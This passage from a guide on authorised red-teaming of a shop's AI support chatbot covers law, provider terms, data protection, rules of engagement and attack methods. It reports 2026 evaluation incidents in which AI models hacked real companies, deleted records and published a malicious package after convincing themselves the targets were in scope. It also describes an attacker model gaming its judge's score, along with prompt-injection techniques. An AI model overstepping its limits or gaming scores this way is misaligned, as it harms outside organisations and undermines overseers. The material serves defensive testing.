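3. A user who deliberately gets past it has therefore gone where he had no authorisation to go.
4. Text that a model generates on the spot is "information" in the Act's sense, just as a stored record would be.
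5. The wording of an attack can prove intent. Nobody adds a string of meaningless symbols to a request by accident when those symbols happen to disable a refusal.

He supports this by comparing the attack to SQL injection, which courts and scholars treat as illegal. Both use crafted input to make a system do something its code normally prevents.

Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley reach the opposite conclusion in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). They reason that after *Van Buren*, a user violates the Act only by obtaining access they lack, not by misusing lawful access. Getting past a filter looks to them like misuse. To call it hacking, a prosecutor would have to argue that the user had entered a forbidden "part of the model", for example by getting it to help with a cyberattack when it would otherwise have refused. They add that whether a site charges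 for access makes no difference.

The way models work supports Henderson and Lemley on this point. A database keeps records where software can restrict access, and SQL injection bypasses that restriction. A model produces polite and abusive answers by the same process, with no separate store of racist abuse to protect, and a jailbreak changes which answers it produces. David C objects to treating prompt injection and SQL injection as alike because a model has no internal boundary between commands and data. His objection also weakens the legal comparison.

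The legal scholar Orin Kerr distinguishes a "real barrier" from a "speed bump" and thinks that only bypassing a real barrier should be a crime. Kilovaty acknowledges that it's hard to say which of these an AI content restriction is. He suggests that the law may eventually have to depend more on what the user intended and what the model produced. He would also limit criminal liability to certain attacks, with malicious code as his clearest example. That would make sense as a new law, but it differs quite a bit from the test that the Supreme Court set out.

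Much of the disagreement concerns jailbreaks that only make a model produce text. But if a chatbot has tools, a customer could use an injection to make it fetch a stranger's address from the shop's order database, which the customer has no right to search. That is much closer to the off-limits files in *Van Buren*, and even someone who accepts Henderson and Lemley's view of jailbreaks could call it unauthorised access.

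The result might then depend on how the shop built the lookup. If code checks each customer's identity and the attacker defeats the check, there was clearly a gate. If the only protection is a sentence in the system prompt telling the model not to reveal other people's orders, a court would have to decide whether an English instruction that the model usually follows, but can break, counts as a gate. If the shop has no protection at all, the customer can argue that the gate was up. A tester would be unwise to rely on any of these arguments, and a shop shouldn't rely on the law to make up for a missing check.

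Indirect injection is even harder to fit into the Act. A fraudster who plants an instruction in a help-page comment has used a comment form that was open to him. The chatbot then follows the instruction when another customer asks a question. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* treats this as an attack that cybercrime law fails to cover.

Courts have not answered the question in the cases that have ended. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, alleging dozens of prompt injection attacks and claiming a violation of the CFAA and a breach of contract. It dropped the case that October after another company bought Pathway (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). It settled a second suit, against Veracity Health (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit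 Against Veracity Health*, 2025). Only the suit against Doximity was still open in November 2025.

Even a ruling in such a case might not settle whether the prompts themselves were lawful. OpenEvidence accused Pathway of using stolen credentials, and it claims that Doximity's engineers posed as doctors, as *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection* describes. A court could decide either dispute on the false identities alone.

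An automated attack may send thousands of messages that no person wrote, which raises the question of who needs permission. In a 2026 case between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, a federal appeals court considered an AI agent that shopped on Amazon for its users. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the court's finding that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", not Perplexity. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) emphasises that the court tied this finding to the technical design, in which Perplexity's own servers never directly accessed Amazon's systems. If the same reasoning applies to attack software, the tester who starts the program needs the permission, even if the tool's maker sells it for lawful use.

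Somebody who tricks a chatbot for money may commit a different crime, fraud. In England, the Fraud Act 2006 covers false statements made to a machine, so a person who lies to get a refund can be guilty even if no human reads the lie. The customer whose kettle arrived intact could be prosecuted under that Act however the courts rule on prompt injection.

### Crime and breach of contract

A test can be legal and still break a contract. The other party may then close the tester's account or sue for losses, but the tester does not face prison. In the Perplexity case, the appeals court said its ruling did not stop Amazon from enforcing access restrictions through its terms of service, according to Ropes & Gray.

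Two sets of terms matter to the shop. Its own website terms apply to its customers, and it can waive them for its testers. The model provider's terms apply to the shop, so only the provider can waive those. If the shop breaches them, the provider can suspend its account in minutes without asking a court, so suspension is a more realistic danger than a court case.

### What the model providers allow

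OpenAI's *Services Agreement*, in a copy from June 2025, does not allow business customers to reverse engineer the services, extract data except as permitted, evade rate limits or "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". OpenAI's consumer terms also include the last restriction. The business agreement has since changed, and ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms, recorded a version dated 1 December 2025 as the one in use in May 2026. A shop should read that version, or any later one, before its test.

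On a sensible reading, the OpenAI clause lets the shop run most of the tests it needs. The clause bars customers from bypassing measures "for the Services", meaning OpenAI's. A £50 limit in the shop's system prompt and a filter the shop installed are the shop's own measures. Getting the model to produce racist abuse is different, because the model's training to refuse is one of OpenAI's safety mitigations. The shop therefore needs OpenAI's written agreement for that test, even though abuse is only a medium priority in its table of harms.

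Anthropic's Usage Policy is more explicit about security work. It permits security research and testing on systems that a customer owns or operates, with the system owner's authorisation, or within an authorised bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for faults they report. This exemption is part of the rules against using Claude to attack computers. It lets a consultant ask Claude to help test the shop's refund code, but it does not give her permission to attack Claude. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic requires its prior authorisation for jailbreaks and prompt injection aimed at harmful output. The policy took effect on 15 September 2025, according to Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025). A further version is due on 12 November 2026, if the listing in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* is correct.

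Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy (version of 17 December 2024) similarly forbids users from bypassing safety filters, for example by manipulating the model to violate Google's policies. Google may make exceptions for educational or scientific purposes. That wording leaves the decision to Google, so a shop that wants to rely on an exception should ask first.

Providers enforce their rules. ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement* reproduces a clause under which Anthropic may throttle, suspend or end a violator's access. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. That total covers every kind of violation, and most of the accounts probably had nothing to do with security testing. Still, an automated monitor will not distinguish a few hundred jailbreak attempts in an afternoon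 by a shop's volunteer from the same attempts by a criminal. If the tests run through the account that serves the live chatbot, a suspension will take customer support offline.

The shop should therefore tell its provider about the test, ask for written approval of the jailbreaks, and use a separate project or account if the provider agrees to one. Secretly opening a second account would look like evasion and could make a suspension more likely. If the provider says no or doesn't reply, the shop can drop the row on abuse and ask instead for the results of the provider's own tests.

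### What the cloud companies allow

Cloud companies have dealt with customers' security tests for much longer, and their rules are clearer. The three largest don't require advance approval for an ordinary test of a customer's own systems.

| Host | Allowed without asking | Forbidden, or only with approval |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | Tests of the customer's own resources, under Microsoft's rules of engagement | Denial-of-service tests, access to anyone else's data, phishing of Microsoft's staff |
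| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Tests of the customer's own resources on a published list of services | Flooding, attacks on AWS's own infrastructure; services off the list need approval |
| Google Cloud | Tests that affect only the customer's own projects | Anything that affects other customers or breaks the acceptable use policy |

Microsoft stopped requiring approval in June 2017. AWS and Google publish their rules on web pages without version dates, so the shop's plan should record the date someone read them.

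A denial-of-service attack tries to make a system unavailable by overloading it. Hosts restrict these attacks because many customers share the same equipment, and one customer's traffic could slow down a hospital's website. The restriction matters for automated red teaming because a program may send thousands of prompts an hour to look for prompt injections, and the host will see only a sudden rise in traffic.

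Permission from the host does not include permission from the model provider, even when one company is both. Microsoft and Google rent out models as well as servers, and a customer who is allowed to test her own virtual machine is not automatically allowed to jailbreak the model it calls.

### When a test exposes a real customer

Suppose a tester changes one digit of an order number, and the chatbot returns a real person's name and address. She has found a missing access check, but she has also read someone's personal data, and the shop now has legal duties to that person.

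Britain's data protection rules come mainly from the UK GDPR, and the EU's version is almost identical on the points that matter here. The law calls for organisations to have a process for regularly testing their security measures. But the shop is the controller, the party that decides why and how the data is used, and it remains responsible for what its testers see. An outside consultant who handles customers' data on the shop's behalf needs a written contract that limits what she may do with it. She might also commit an offence under the Data Protection Act 2018 if she knowingly or recklessly obtains personal data without the shop's consent.

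The shop must then decide whether there has been a personal data breach, which includes any unauthorised disclosure of personal data or access to it. If a named tester was authorised to handle such records, it may not be a breach for her to see one. Ordinary customers may already have made the same typing mistake, which would be more serious, so the shop should search its old conversations for replies that contained someone else's order. If it finds any, it must tell the Information Commissioner's Office within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put the people concerned at risk. If the risk is high, it must tell those people too. It must also keep an internal record of every breach, including those it doesn't report.

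The 72 hours can start in the middle of a test, so the testers need to know whom to call. They should stop at the first real record, because one is enough to prove the fault and collecting more would expose more people without teaching the programmer anything.

Copies of the address will now be in the tester's spreadsheet, possibly in a screenshot, and in the model provider's logs, because the order record was part of the text sent to the model. The tester should black out the details in her notes, and the shop should check how long the provider keeps its logs. The shop should use invented customers and orders from the start, since they avoid nearly all of these problems.

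### Why the rule makes sense even where the law is unclear

Some of the legal questions may take years to resolve, but the practical reasons for testing only what you own or have permission to test don't depend on the answers.

An outsider can't see what is connected to a chatbot. When the shop's consultant asks for a false refund, she knows that it will go to a test account. A stranger who types the same words doesn't know whether real money will move, or whether a clerk will have to spend an afternoon correcting the accounts. If he plants an instruction in a comment on a help page, the next real customer who asks about returns may receive his fake link. Even if he means no harm, he has no way to contain it. Only the owner can replace the live database with a copy before the attack starts. Even professional tests have reached strangers' systems. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish,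 2026) examines whether OpenAI and Anthropic could be liable under the CFAA after such incidents in July 2026.

Fixing a fault also depends on the owner. In an authorised test, someone has already agreed to receive the findings and fix the faults. An uninvited tester may send his report to a general enquiries address where nobody understands it. The fault then remains, and one more person knows about it. If he loses patience and publishes the method, criminals can use it before the shop has fixed the fault.

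An unauthorised test also makes work for the people who defend the system, because a test and an attack produce the same entries in a log. Staff who see somebody trying one order number after another have to assume it's an attack, and may shut down the chatbot, call in an outside firm or go to the police. While they investigate a well-meaning stranger, they may miss a thief. Cuthbert's suspicions about the donation site may have been sincere, but whoever received the alarm couldn't know that. When the shop has authorised the test, staff can find out with one phone call whether the traffic belongs to it.

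Permission is also a matter of fairness to the customers whose addresses might leak. They gave the shop their addresses so that it could deliver their kettles. They can reasonably expect the shop to check its own security, and can hold it responsible if a check goes wrong. They have no such relationship with a stranger who decides to experiment on them, however skilled he is.

Requiring the owner's permission has a drawback, because some owners never test and would rather not know about flaws. The Record quotes Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the British government, warning that a defence tied to professional status would "criminalise the individual, not the act". These concerns are a good reason for owners to publish terms under which outsiders may test, but a much weaker reason for outsiders to test without permission, since they would be imposing a risk on customers who can't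 refuse it.

### A written authorisation for the shop

The written terms of a test are usually called the rules of engagement. They include the scope, which lists the systems, accounts and data the test may touch and the methods it may use. The version below, for the shop's chatbot, is based on the one-page plan and reserves one of the consultant's five days for repeating attacks after the repairs.

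| Term | Entry |
|---|---|
| Authorised by | The shop's operations director, on behalf of the shop only |
| Testers | The consultant, two returns clerks, four colleagues and one volunteer, all listed by name |
| Dates | 9 to 12 November 2026, 09:00 to 18:00; repeat tests on 30 November |
| Systems in scope | The test copy of the chatbot at a stated address, with the versions of its model, system prompt and filters |
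| Systems out of scope | The live chatbot and website; the live systems of the payment company and the courier; the cloud company's own systems; the model provider's systems, except through the normal interface |
| Accounts and data | Twenty invented customers with invented orders, and copies of the help pages with test comments |
| Methods allowed | Ordinary questions; direct injection; indirect injection through the test comments; requests for other test customers' orders; automated prompts, at no more than 20 a minute |
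| Methods that need a supplier's approval | Jailbreaks that seek racist abuse, by the volunteer only, once the model provider's written approval is attached |
| Forbidden | Flooding any system; contacting real customers; using any password found during the test; collecting more examples than are needed to prove a fault |
| Stop at once if | A real customer's data appears, real money moves, the live website slows down or a supplier objects |
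| Contacts | The head of web development, on a number that someone answers throughout testing hours; the data-protection lead; the suppliers' security contacts |
| Records | Inputs and outputs go in one restricted spreadsheet, with personal data blacked out; the shop deletes what it no longer needs by 29 January 2027 |
| Findings | Testers report to the shop first and publish only with its written agreement |
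| Protection for testers | The shop will not sue, discipline or report anyone for actions within these terms |

The director's entry includes the words "on behalf of the shop only" because the director can't promise anything for the other companies. Their approvals, or copies of the public rules the shop relies on, belong in an appendix, each with its date. If the shop's model were Claude, for example, the new policy that ConductAtlas lists would take effect on the last day of the main test, and someone would have to read it before the repeat tests on 30 November.

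The protection for testers covers employees as well as the consultant. A returns clerk who spends a day trying to cheat her employer's refund system should have a signed page explaining why. The protection also needs a limit, which the words "within these terms" supply. If the consultant moves from the test copy to the live payment system, she loses the shop's protection and may be committing a crime.

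Everyone on the contact list and whoever watches the shop's logs should receive the document before 9 November. If the shop wants to find out whether its defenders would notice an attack, it can keep the test secret from most of them. At least one person who can stop an emergency response still has to know about it and be reachable during testing.

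## Keeping an authorised test inside its limits

The shop's written authorisation puts the payment company's live system out of scope. The testers must respect that limit, but the chatbot's refund function will contact whatever address is in its settings. If someone made the test copy by duplicating the live chatbot, that address is still the real payment company's, and the consultant's first successful attack will move real money.

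### How a permitted test reaches other people

When a test affects people outside it, the cause is usually the chatbot's tools. If a chatbot can email a refund confirmation, book a courier or open a support ticket, every successful attack on it affects somebody outside the test. Invented details can also affect real people. If a tester makes up a customer with a plausible email address, that address may belong to a stranger, who will then receive the messages meant for the customer.

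Parts that the test and live chatbots share are harder to spot. For example, the test copy may have its own help pages, but both chatbots may search a single index of both sets. An instruction a tester plants in a test comment can then appear in an answer to a real customer.

The danger is greater when the attacker is an AI agent, a model that chooses its own steps and carries them out with tools. If the test chatbot is offline, a consultant will phone the head of web development, but an agent with a web browser and the goal of getting a refund may search for the shop's name and continue the test on the live chatbot.

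### Tests in 2026 that reached other organisations

Agents strayed in a similar way several times in 2026, during tests of how well new models could hack. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model proves it broke into another machine by finding a string hidden there. Irregular, a testing firm in Tel Aviv, ran them for several AI companies and set them in fictional businesses.

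The fullest disclosure is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. Anthropic's Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open, and their instructions set no limits on where to look for the hidden string. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular and said that neither company had known the connection was open. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who similarly said that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which left it unclear how each side expected the tests to run.

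Three organisations suffered break-ins:

- Irregular had given one fictional company a name that matched a real website's address. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target and attacked the real company in four separate runs. It got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further in.
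- An unreleased research model broke into another company's application. It stopped once it had concluded that the target was real.

None of the victims raised the alarm, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its own tests had got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests the day it began the search, found the three incidents by the next day, and notified Irregular and the victims on 27 July. The earliest incident dated from April, and Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained to Anthropic that it had gone undetected for roughly three months.

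In a September follow-up, Anthropic (2026) reported a fourth incident, from January, that the search of 141,006 test runs had missed. It found the incident while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that is now investigating. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of the real company's records. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

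The follow-up also changed the explanation. In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had written that they were in a simulation. By September it thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. It said they had acted recklessly, and that their reasoning had leaned towards the convenient conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was in scope because the name matched and the network allowed the connection.

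Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended. Both explanations can be true, but the network matters more to anyone planning a test, because an offline environment protects outsiders even if the model reasons badly.

Meta confirmed a similar case on 5 August. It said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Unnamed sources told Mann that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had made changes to the other company's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*).

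On 18 September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. The fictional company in that exercise also shared its name with a real one. Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test* quotes Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, who said that the model had treated the three websites as within its scope and had stopped in each case. She added that Google had made sure the companies knew and had worked with Irregular on changes to the testing. Irregular says it told the affected AI companies in late July. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended. That description is generous, since the model stopped only after it had entered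 other companies' systems.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the matching name to human oversight. The firm says that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and traces the public disclosures to a single scenario. The single-scenario claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three July incidents involved a different fictional scenario. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, criticises Irregular for giving no dates, no named owners for its corrective measures and no criteria for outsiders to verify them. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said on 3 November that nobody had configured the isolation controls for the tests and that the firm had corrected this the day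 it found out, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

### Safeguards and the failures they prevent

The shop's first safeguard is a separate test copy with its own database, search index, passwords and supplier accounts, so that an attack can't slow down the live chatbot or reach its customers. The copy also needs protection from outsiders. Allens (2026), a law firm, says testing environments are a surprisingly common source of breaches and often contain live data. According to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*, Meta paid a researcher $300,000 for finding a flaw that exposed conversations and access tokens on machines where staff were trying out Muse, an AI agent, before launch.

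Invented customer records limit the harm if the copy leaks, and they prove a fault just as well as real ones. According to The Hacker News, the security firm Varonis gave a test agent a mailbox of made-up business data, and one plain email got it to send mock access keys and a fake customer list to an outside address. Somebody has to check that the invented names aren't already in use. For email addresses, the shop can use example.com, a domain reserved for examples.

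A dummy tool logs a request instead of acting on it, which prevents real payments, parcels and emails. When the model requests a £32 refund for a kettle that arrived intact, the dummy records the order number and amount and returns the confirmation the payment company would have sent. The log entry shows that the attack worked. The shop should replace only the last step, where its software contacts another company. If it also replaces the code that looks up orders or enforces the £50 limit, the testers can't find any faults in that code.

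Irregular's exercises lacked an allowlist, a list of permitted network destinations used to block all other connections. The shop's test copy needs to reach little beyond the model provider and perhaps the payment company's test system. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to verify that configuration before every evaluation. The shop can check its own configuration by trying to open an ordinary website from the test machine, and should not start the test if the page loads.

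If the attacker is an agent, its instructions should also state the scope of the test. Anthropic now recommends phrasing limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claiming that there is no internet. If that claim is false, it could lead the model to treat real systems as part of the simulation. But an agent may ignore an order, so the instructions can only supplement the network block.

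A rate limit protects suppliers from floods of traffic, but the shop also needs a spending limit to protect it from its own mistakes. The authorisation allows 20 automated prompts a minute, or 10,800 in a nine-hour day. At a made-up price of 2p per exchange, that costs £216. If somebody forgets to switch the program off at six on Thursday evening, it will send another 104,400 prompts by nine on Monday morning, costing £2,088, without exceeding the rate limit. A spending cap would stop this if it blocked further calls rather than just sending a warning.

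Live monitoring catches a stray action while someone can still limit the damage. Before July, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after the fact. It has since built a monitor that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards, but these would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. The shop should therefore base its alerts on the tool log and network connections, with a phone call for any attempt to reach an address that isn't on the allowlist.

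A stop switch must not depend on the attacking program. Revoking the test copy's keys and cutting its network connection stops new actions, but emails already in a queue may still be sent, so someone should rehearse the switch before the test and check what still gets out. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US security agencies, warns that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed, and wants every system to have a plan for that period before deployment. The shop can plan to leave its test copy switched off and keep the logs.

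After the test, the shop removes the planted comments, closes the test accounts, revokes passwords and reverses any change it made to let the testers in, so that none of these causes trouble later. It should keep a record of the set-up for each day of testing. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* discusses the case of a testing firm that discovers three months later that its set-up was wrong. Without such a record, the firm can't tell its clients whether the error affected their tests.

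### The cost of a safer copy

The more the copy differs from the live product, the less its results apply to that product. A test with twenty invented customers and tidy orders won't show how the chatbot handles a delivery note in Polish or an account that two people share. If the dummy payment tool confirms every request, the test can't show how the chatbot explains a failed refund. The shop learns very little about these areas when such a test finds no faults in them.

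Signs that a situation is artificial can also change how a model behaves. Anthropic recreated parts of the 2026 incidents in simulation, and in one version Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world. An order for "Test Customer 1" at "1 Test Street" could affect the shop's chatbot in the same way, so the invented records should look ordinary.

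Irregular uses the same concern to defend internet access in some tests. Real attackers use the internet, so a scenario without it may underestimate what a model could do for them. Realism can justify some access, but that access still needs limits. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access to make its tests realistic, and in a small number of runs the agents took action against real people. ComplexDiscovery reports that AISI said the attempts failed and that it found no resulting harm. AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened its internet controls, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs its tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that most testing could resume.

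The shop's choice is easier because its testers don't need the open internet. It can keep the model version, system prompt, filters, search program and access checks identical to the live ones, and replace only the records and the last step of each tool. The final report should list every replacement next to the findings that depend on it. After launch, a named tester can place a real order and ask the live chatbot a few honest questions about it. The current authorisation puts the live chatbot out of scope, so the director would have to approve this check first.

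### What applies to a shop and what applies to laboratories

The laboratories told capable models to break into something and ran them without the safeguards that normally block such work, neither of which a shop does when it tests its chatbot. Anthropic's new rules for outside testers don't apply to customers who use models with those safeguards in place. Three US agencies published ten voluntary practices on 16 October, and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes them as guidance for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) adds that companies deploying agents can use them too. But the practices concern agents that depart from their instructions unprompted. Most mishaps in the shop's test would come from prompt injection, and the agencies treat actions caused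 that way as instructed.

| Measure | Shop testing a support chatbot | Laboratory testing hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| Block the internet by default and check the block before each session | Yes | Yes, with further layers in case one fails |
| Check that invented names and addresses are free | Yes, once before the test | Yes, before every run, because new websites keep appearing |
| Write the scope into the attacker's instructions | Yes, if the attacker is an agent | Yes |
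| Watch the test live | Yes, with simple alerts and a person on call | Yes, with software that blocks actions automatically |
| Confirm that the target is reachable and the task solvable | Yes, a quick check each morning | Yes, because agents look elsewhere when a task is impossible |
| Have the model try to break out of its test environment first, under close supervision | No | Yes |
| Find and fix training tasks that reward cheating | No, this is the model provider's job | Yes |

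A shop could easily repeat the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The consultant may assume a developer has closed the network connection, while the developer assumes the consultant needs it open. The rules of engagement should name the person who closes it and a different person who checks that it is closed.

The shop can also restrict what an automated attacker can do. To test a support chatbot, the program needs only one function, which sends a message to the test copy and returns the reply. It doesn't need a browser, a command line or a password to anything else. Without them, the attacking model can affect the outside world only through the chatbot's own tools, and dummies have replaced the parts of those tools that carry out actions.

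## Running the attacks by hand and by program

On the morning of 9 November, the shop's consultant has a test copy of the chatbot, twenty invented customers and four days. She can type attacks herself, or write down what an attack should achieve and let a program send hundreds of messages. She will probably do both, and it makes sense to start by hand because she can't give a program useful directions until she knows how the chatbot behaves.

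### A session by hand

The tester starts by posing as an ordinary customer. She asks for refunds on a kettle that arrived broken and on one that never arrived, and notes what the chatbot asks her, which claims it accepts without proof and which tools it calls. It always asks for an order number and a reason, but never for a photograph.

This suggests to her that the model may accept a customer's claim that the shop has already agreed to a refund. To test this, she picks an invented order for a kettle that arrived intact and opens two new conversations. In one, she admits that the kettle works and asks for her money back. In the other, she sends the same message plus a sentence claiming that a staff member has approved the refund. If only the second request succeeds, the added sentence is probably the cause, but she has to repeat both requests because a model can answer the same message differently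 each time.

She then changes one thing at a time. She might name a manager instead of a clerk, or move the claim from her message to the order's delivery note. If she changed the claim, the order and the language together, a successful attack would reveal a fault but give the programmer little idea where to look. She also needs a new conversation for each attempt, because the shop's software sends the earlier messages to the model with each new one, and an old refusal can affect the next answer.

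She saves the full conversation and configuration for every attempt, including the failures. The shop's plan already records the versions of the model, system prompt and filters, so she adds the help-page passages that the search program found and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Without these details, nobody can repeat the attack later and know whether a fix made the difference.

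She saves the tool log too, because the chatbot's replies don't reliably show what it did. It may promise a refund without requesting one. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a reply from a practice chatbot that was supposed to protect a database table. The reply refused the request and then listed the table's contents, including the secret, so a tester who read only the first line would have recorded the attack as a failure.

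### Handing the work to a program

A program can repeat much of this routine if someone specifies the steps. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, people could use what they knew about a situation to devise an attack, but AI agents needed detailed descriptions of the methods to use. People often both wrote attacks and judged the results, while an agent usually did only one.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe human and automated attackers as following the same cycle: propose an attack, score the result, select the promising attempts and update the approach. For the shop, an automated version might run like this:

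1. The consultant sets a goal that a program can check, such as "the dummy payment tool receives a refund request for an order that arrived intact".
2. An attacker model receives the goal and a description of the chatbot, and writes a message.
3. The program sends the message to the target, which is the test copy, and collects the reply and the tool log.
4. A judge decides whether the attempt succeeded. For this goal, a simple rule that reads the tool log is enough.
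5. If the attempt failed, the attacker model receives the earlier messages, replies and scores, and writes a revised attempt.
6. The program stops when it succeeds, or when it reaches a limit on attempts, time or money.

Nearly all early attempts fail, so a judge that answers only yes or no gives the attacker model no information about how to improve. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a second model rate each attempt from 1 to 10 and comment on it. But an attacker can learn to raise its score without achieving the goal. In one of their experiments, the attacker raised its score by repeating a string many times, which revealed almost nothing about the defence. The researchers checked all their reported attacks by hand. The shop can use a model's ratings to guide the search and the tool log to decide which attacks succeeded.

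Nasr and colleagues allowed 800 queries per scenario, though most of their searches stopped improving after 100 to 200. At the shop's authorised rate of 20 prompts a minute, 800 queries take 40 minutes. At a made-up price of 2p per exchange, they cost £16, plus the cost of the attacker model and the judge.

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a system for much larger runs, which takes goals in plain English and builds the attacks itself. Its developers report that it ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours with no human-written code, and that around 85% succeeded. The case study tested a model on its own, so it doesn't show how the system would do against a complete shop chatbot with filters and access checks.

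### Attacks that take several messages

A single-turn attack puts everything into one message, while a multi-turn attack spreads it over a conversation. For example, a customer could ask whether a very late parcel counts as missing, get the chatbot to agree that hers is very late, and then claim a refund for a missing item. None of these messages looks like an attack, so a filter that checks each one separately may let them all through. The chatbot's earlier answers also become part of the model's input, so a careless concession supports the next request.

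Multi-turn tests take longer, because ten attempts of five messages each need fifty exchanges. The attacker model also has to decide when to give up on a conversation and start another. A shop that tests only single messages will miss failures that a customer can cause just by persisting for several messages.

### Planting text in the chatbot's sources

To test indirect injection, the consultant has to put text where a real attacker would put it. If she types the same instruction into the chat window, it is labelled as a user's message and the input filter checks it. A comment on a help page reaches the model through the search program instead. The filter may never check the comment, and the search program may split it or fail to find it. She can therefore learn little about the comment from a test in the chat window, whether or not the attack works there.

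She adds the instruction to a test comment and waits until the search index includes it. Then she logs in as a different test customer and asks an ordinary question about returns. If the chatbot behaves normally, she checks which passages the search program retrieved. The model has resisted the attack only if the comment was among them. Otherwise, she needs to ask a question that makes the program retrieve the comment. She repeats the test for every source that outsiders can write to, such as delivery notes, account names and messages from the courier.

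OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker model trained to find injections. Each training scenario specifies what the attacker controls, such as part of a file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool. The shop should be equally specific about what the attacker controls in its own tests. An attacker who can write one short comment is much weaker than one who can edit a whole help page, and a test that confuses them will exaggerate the danger.

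A planted instruction is most dangerous when the victim notices nothing wrong. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest in which participants wrote text that was placed in the result of a tool call, and an attack counted only if the AI agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. In a similar attack on the shop's chatbot, a customer would get a correct answer about returns, with a link to a fake refund site underneath.

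### Three free tools

The consultant doesn't have to write the loop herself. Three open-source tools already do much of the work, although they suit different jobs.

garak is a scanner from the chip company NVIDIA, and its documentation of 16 October 2026 describes a pre-release of version 0.17.2. It contains a library of probes, each aimed at a known weakness. Some hide a request in an encoding, some use role play, and others try to get a model to repeat its training data or recommend software packages that don't exist. Many probes send fixed prompts, but some adapt, including a prototype in which an attacker model reacts to the target's replies. By default, garak collects ten responses to each prompt.

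garak uses components called detectors to judge the responses, mostly with a classifier or by looking for keywords. Its developers say the results are not scientifically valid, because scores from different probes share no common scale. To help users interpret a score, garak's *Calibration* compares it with results from a selection of other models.

The main limitation for the shop is that a general library contains nothing about the shop's refund policy. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* lets testers choose which behaviours to probe, because acceptable behaviour depends on where a model is deployed, but the consultant would probably still have to write her own detector for wrongful refunds. She should also avoid the default settings, which run every probe, including requests for malicious code and jailbreaks that her authorisation doesn't cover.

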